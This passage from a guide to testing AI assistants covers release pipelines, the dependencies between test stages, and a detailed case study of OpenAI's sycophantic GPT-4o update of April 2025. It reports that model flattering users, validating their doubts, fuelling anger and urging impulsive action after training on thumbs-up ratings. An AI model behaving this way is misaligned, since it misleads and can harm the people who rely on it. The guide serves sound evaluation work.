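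The first fault's small size helps explain why an average score would miss it. If the misrouted requests had passed a test 50% of the time instead of 95% (invented figures), a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the overall pass rate by only 0.36 percentage points. But the harm was concentrated, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

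Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, adding a check for unexpected characters, and planning to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their reports had helped isolate the faults.

The shop rents its model, so faults like these could reach its customers even when the shop itself has released nothing new. It can run a small set of stored questions through the live assistant every day and give customers an easy way to report bad answers. The daily questions would reveal a sudden widespread failure, and customer reports might be the first sign of one that affects only a few people.

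## How does a mistake in one stage affect the others?

Later stages of testing rely on earlier ones, so an early mistake can make later results misleading even if the later testers do everything right. Suppose the shop gives only store credit for returned sale items, but the specification doesn't mention this. The test set then contains no questions about sale items, the model judge has no criterion for them, and the red teamers don't think to try them. The release report shows 97% accuracy even though the assistant promises customers cash refunds that the shop won't pay.

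### What each stage needs

| Stage | Needs from earlier work | If that is missing | What it can reveal about other stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The decision to be made and the costliest mistakes | Later tests measure things that matter little | Aims that conflict |
| Test set | Testable requirements and a list of likely users | Some requirements have no cases | Questions whose right answer nobody has decided |
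| Prompt design | Requirements and tuning cases | Developers fix the faults they happen to notice and cause others | Requirements that no single prompt can meet |
| Scoring | Clear criteria and correct reference answers | Developers tune the prompt to a faulty score | Criteria that two graders read differently |
| Hallucination tests | Current documents, and labels showing which passages answer each question | An outdated rule counts as supported | Documents that contradict each other |
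| Safety tests | A list of harms and the exact build customers will use | Testers attack the wrong build or look for the wrong harms | New test cases and missing rules |
| Bias tests | Named groups, enough cases for each, and a scorer checked on each | A gap between groups stays hidden | Customers whom the test set left out |
| Release decision | Thresholds and a full set of results for one build | The launch date settles the matter | Faults in trials and live use that no test covered |

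The last column shows why teams rarely go through the stages only once. Criteria drift is one reason. Engineers at Dropbox add low-scoring conversations from live use to their test sets. Kulkarni and colleagues report that these conversations revealed problems that generated questions often missed, such as poor retrieval of rare file formats and prompts cut off because they were too long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes retesting the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) from earlier rounds of testing.

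A rule in the specification can easily go untested, because people may assume that a written rule is being checked. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. The report covers whether the model avoids destructive actions on data, but doesn't clearly include a test of whether it pauses for approval when it should.

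Software can write some of the missing tests. *SpecEval* (2025) presents a tool that turns written rules into test prompts and uses model judges to grade the answers. Its dataset has 2,360 prompts based on rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tool can't help with a rule that nobody wrote, like the one on sale items. To find requirements without tests, a small shop would need only a spreadsheet listing the test cases for each requirement.

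### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

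OpenAI had a review process with several parts:

- **Offline evaluations** used stored cases to measure mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- **Expert testing** consisted of experienced staff talking to the model and judging whether its behaviour felt right. The company called these sessions "vibe checks".
- **Safety evaluations** could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress.
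- **Frontier-risk tests and red teaming** applied to the most capable models, and red teaming also to risky new kinds of product.
- **A/B tests** gave the model to a small number of users and measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and chose to release it.

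*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the same decision. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. The version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH, made users more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user.

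The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a company Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal test result, which would be a fault in the process.

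OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. After two days of monitoring, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began returning to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Where the process failed

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But no test used in release decisions measured sycophancy, so there was no score to compare with a threshold. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

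This left the expert testers' impressions as the only warning, and those deciding on the release weighed them against results that were little help in detecting the same problem. The offline evaluations measured other qualities, and the A/B test measured what people liked, which often includes flattery.

The A/B test was also less independent than it seemed. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in training, so the model had learned partly from the kind of feedback that the A/B test then measured. This made a good result likely whether or not the answers served users well. The shop would make the same mistake if it tuned its prompt to raise customers' ratings and then cited those ratings as proof that the advice was correct.

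OpenAI had tested many of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The lack of a sycophancy test may also have affected the fix. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, partly to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. A sycophancy score for each old version would have shown how much of the problem remained.

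### What OpenAI changed, and what is known since

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality, hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an opt-in trial of some updates, and improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI had already promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

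Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provided more evidence in August. On stored conversations, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

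The improvement is large, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scorer produced the test results, they would miss any sycophancy it had failed to detect in training, so outside evidence matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, also found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in ChatGPT and more likely to push back, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

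The gap between the Model Spec and the tests has narrowed too. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 of the Model Spec's requirements. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Each of the 225 requirements has a test, but with fewer than three prompts per requirement on average, the set can't measure compliance with each one precisely. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so a preference for its own answers may have raised its score slightly.

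It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now gives warnings more weight. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows that tests for mental health and emotional reliance had become a standard part of the review before release. OpenAI published the results and released GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored lower than the October version of GPT-5 Instant on both mental health (0.883, down from 0.944) and emotional reliance (0.945, down from 0.986).

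A closer parallel is a ChatGPT update from August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the update's system card, reports a statistically significant drop in the share of acceptable messages in long simulated conversations about self-harm. The share fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so unacceptable messages became three times as common. Online tests showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI released the update while it continued to investigate the difference.

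Once again, OpenAI had given a good online result more weight than a warning. This time it had measured and disclosed the problem, and the figures don't describe ordinary use because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card explains that A/B tests give very uncertain estimates of such rare failures, so finding no increase was weak reassurance. The decision is hard to reconcile with the promise of 2025. Neither the GPT-5.1 card nor the August 2026 one reports a separate sycophancy score, so outsiders can't track it from one release to the next.

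OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had first removed the model when it released GPT-5, but restored it after some paying users asked for it back, partly because they preferred its warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

### A simple model of the chain

Testing stops a failure only if the specification rules it out, a test case triggers it, the scorer recognises it, and someone acts on the result. Suppose the chances of these four things are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95 (all invented). If they are independent, the chance of stopping a failure is:

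0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.41, or 41%

The table follows 1,000 possible failures through the chain:

| | Chance | Failures remaining in the chain | Failures missed at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specified** | 0.90 | 900 | 100 |
| **Covered by a case** | 0.80 | 720 | 180 |
| **Scored correctly** | 0.60 | 432 | 288 |
| **Acted on** | 0.95 | 410 | 22 |

Most failures reach customers, even though none of the four chances looks very low. Improving scoring, the weakest step, helps most. Raising its chance from 0.6 to 0.9 would stop 62% of failures, whereas acting on every result would stop only 43%. If scoring stayed at 0.6, the chain couldn't stop more than 60% of failures even if every other step were perfect. In the GPT-4o case, no release test covered sycophancy, so this chain could not have stopped it however well the other steps worked.

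In practice, the steps' chances of success are seldom independent, mainly because the same people's blind spots affect several steps. A team that never thinks about customers who write in dialect will leave them out of the specification, the test set and the examples for the judge. Suppose half of all failures are familiar, with chances of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9 for the first three steps, and half are unfamiliar, with chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The averages are the same as before, and staff still act on 95% of results. Testing would now stop about 86% of the familiar failures but only 14% of the unfamiliar ones, or 50% overall. The simple calculation therefore underestimates how many failures testing stops overall and greatly overestimates how many unfamiliar ones it stops.

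Improving one step can also weaken another. If the team raises scoring to 0.9 by making the judge stricter, it will probably get more false alarms. If staff then start ignoring alarms and act on only 65% of results, testing will stop 42% of failures, hardly more than before.

The chain also leaves out other ways of finding a fault. Someone who reads conversations freely may notice a problem that neither the specification nor the test set covers, as OpenAI's expert testers did. If readers caught 30% of the failures that the chain missed, and the team acted on what they found, the total would rise from 41% to 59%. This gain is almost as large as the one the shop would get from the better scorer.

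### What to rerun after a change

A test result describes the build that the testers ran. When the team changes something, it should ask which results the change could affect:

| Change | What to rerun | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | All tests of the whole product, including safety and bias | Any instruction can affect any answer |
| Model | The same tests, plus the judge's check against people's labels | The new model may make mistakes that the judge misses |
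| Policy documents | Search, accuracy and groundedness tests, after updating the reference answers | An old reference answer would mark the new rule as wrong |
| Input or output filter | Harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble them, and ordinary questions from each group | A stricter filter may block dialects or angry complaints |
| Judge or criteria | The judge's check against labels, then new scores for stored answers from the old and new builds | The scores may change even though the answers have not |

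New documents can also make an unanswerable question answerable. If the shop adds a page on headphone warranties, the assistant should stop handing that question to staff. If outsiders wrote any of the new text, the team should also repeat the tests for hidden instructions.

The first row makes sense even for a small edit. Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many regressions came from prompts rather than new models. Changing a single word could sharply reduce citation accuracy or spoil the formatting. Commey's generic rules likewise helped with one task but harmed another.

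Safety results are especially risky to carry over, because a change can improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. The main GPT-5 chat model was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but did significantly worse on tests involving threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity, but they could assess them only because they had rerun the tests.

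A model's name doesn't reliably identify a build either. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and an older one in OpenAI's tools for programming and office work. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5, accessed through the programming interface, showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in August 2025. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Sycophancy can also differ between a chat product and the programming interface to the same model, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). The shop rents its model through such an interface, so it can't assume that tests of ChatGPT apply to its assistant.

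Reusing results is sometimes reasonable. GPT-5 has a "pro" setting that runs the same model with more computation, and OpenAI treated the standard model's safety results as a good guide to this setting instead of repeating the tests. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes separate tests of the pro setting where it could materially change the risk. This is a sensible compromise if someone records the assumption that the other results carry over and checks it on a sample. The shop can reuse results more freely when a change, such as a new colour for the chat window, doesn't affect the inputs to the model, search step, filters or scorer.

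Mistakes in the tests themselves also require new results. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because the evaluations had been misconfigured. If the shop finds a similar error, it should recalculate the scores and reconsider any decision that relied on them. Chrome for Developers' *Build your evaluation pipeline* warns against a more ordinary mistake, which is counting an answer as failed when the judge's server is overloaded and never returns a verdict. This makes the product look worse than it is, so the software should record an error instead.

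### Quick checks and full runs

Running every test after every edit would be slow and expensive, so teams divide the work. Dropbox's practice and the advice in Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* are similar:

| When | Dropbox | Chrome's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | About 150 questions, repeated after merging with checks of speed and cost | 10–30 inputs checked by code, and about 30 graded by a model judge |
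| Before a major release | Larger, more varied sets with stricter thresholds | About 1,000 fixed inputs, then 1,000 drawn at random from an unseen pool |
| Human review | 5–10% of the regression tests | A random sample of outputs, as the final sign-off |
| After release | Continuous scoring of sampled conversations | Tests on live traffic, with failures added to the test set |

Dropbox chose its 150 questions to cover critical situations, including questions with no answer and questions in languages other than English. Each run records the versions of the search step, prompt and model. Chrome's guidance uses the example of ThemeBuilder, which writes mottos and picks colours for companies' websites. Its 30 judged cases are eight ordinary requests, 16 difficult ones and six hostile ones.

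Small test sets can catch only large faults. If 95% of answers pass, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for 150 independent cases and 1.4 points for 1,000. A quick check on a small set will show that citations have disappeared, but it could easily miss a two-point fall in accuracy.

Chrome for Developers expects a perfect score on the 30 judged cases and tells developers to stop and fix anything that fails. This may be too strict for outputs that vary. A product that passes each case 99% of the time would pass all 30 only 74% of the time, so about one run in four would stop because of a rare failure. A better method, from Chrome's pipeline guide, is to generate five to ten outputs for each case and set a threshold for the share that pass.

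The score on fixed inputs can also drop because the model's supplier or the judge has changed, so developers can't be certain that their code is broken, although the guidance claims they can. The same pipeline guide recommends recording the judge's version with every result for this reason.

Its advice to run only the tests that a change affects also needs care. In ThemeBuilder, a developer who changes the colour logic can skip the test for toxic mottos if separate code or a separate prompt handles the colours. But the refund assistant has one system prompt for everything, so an edit about gift cards could affect how it responds to abuse. The shop can use a smaller set of tests for a quick check, but that set should include a few cases of every kind.

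### Fixed sequence or continuous evaluation?

Some teams prefer to complete the stages in order, with a final test and a formal decision. Others test continuously, in small amounts, during development and after release.

Testing in a fixed sequence gives the team a firm basis for its final decision. Everyone tests the same build against settled criteria, and the developers have not seen the final test cases. An outside reviewer can also see what the team knew when it approved the release. The main drawback is delay. If red teamers find a serious fault in the last week, the team may have to revise the specification and repeat every stage, and it will be tempted not to because the launch date is close.

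Continuous evaluation finds many faults within minutes of the change that caused them. It can detect when a supplier changes a model without warning, and it shows where problems occur in real use. Anthropic, for example, classified conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company reported sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A team needs this breakdown, not just the average, to know where to add test cases.

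Developers who see the same scores every day tend to overfit the product to them. Small losses can also accumulate. If a team accepts any build that scores no more than one point below the last, accuracy could fall by ten points over ten builds without any build being rejected. The team therefore needs to compare each build with a fixed threshold as well as with the previous one.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o doesn't show that either method is better. Without a test for sycophancy, a formal decision was little use, and running the same tests more often would not have helped. Monitoring revealed the problem only after the update had reached users.

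For most products, it makes sense to test continuously during development and run a fixed sequence of tests before release. Dropbox's practice and Chrome's guidance both come close to this. At the shop, developers would run a quick set of tests after every edit, then freeze a build for the full tests. If those tests found a fault that had to be fixed, the developers would fix it in a new build and start the full tests again.
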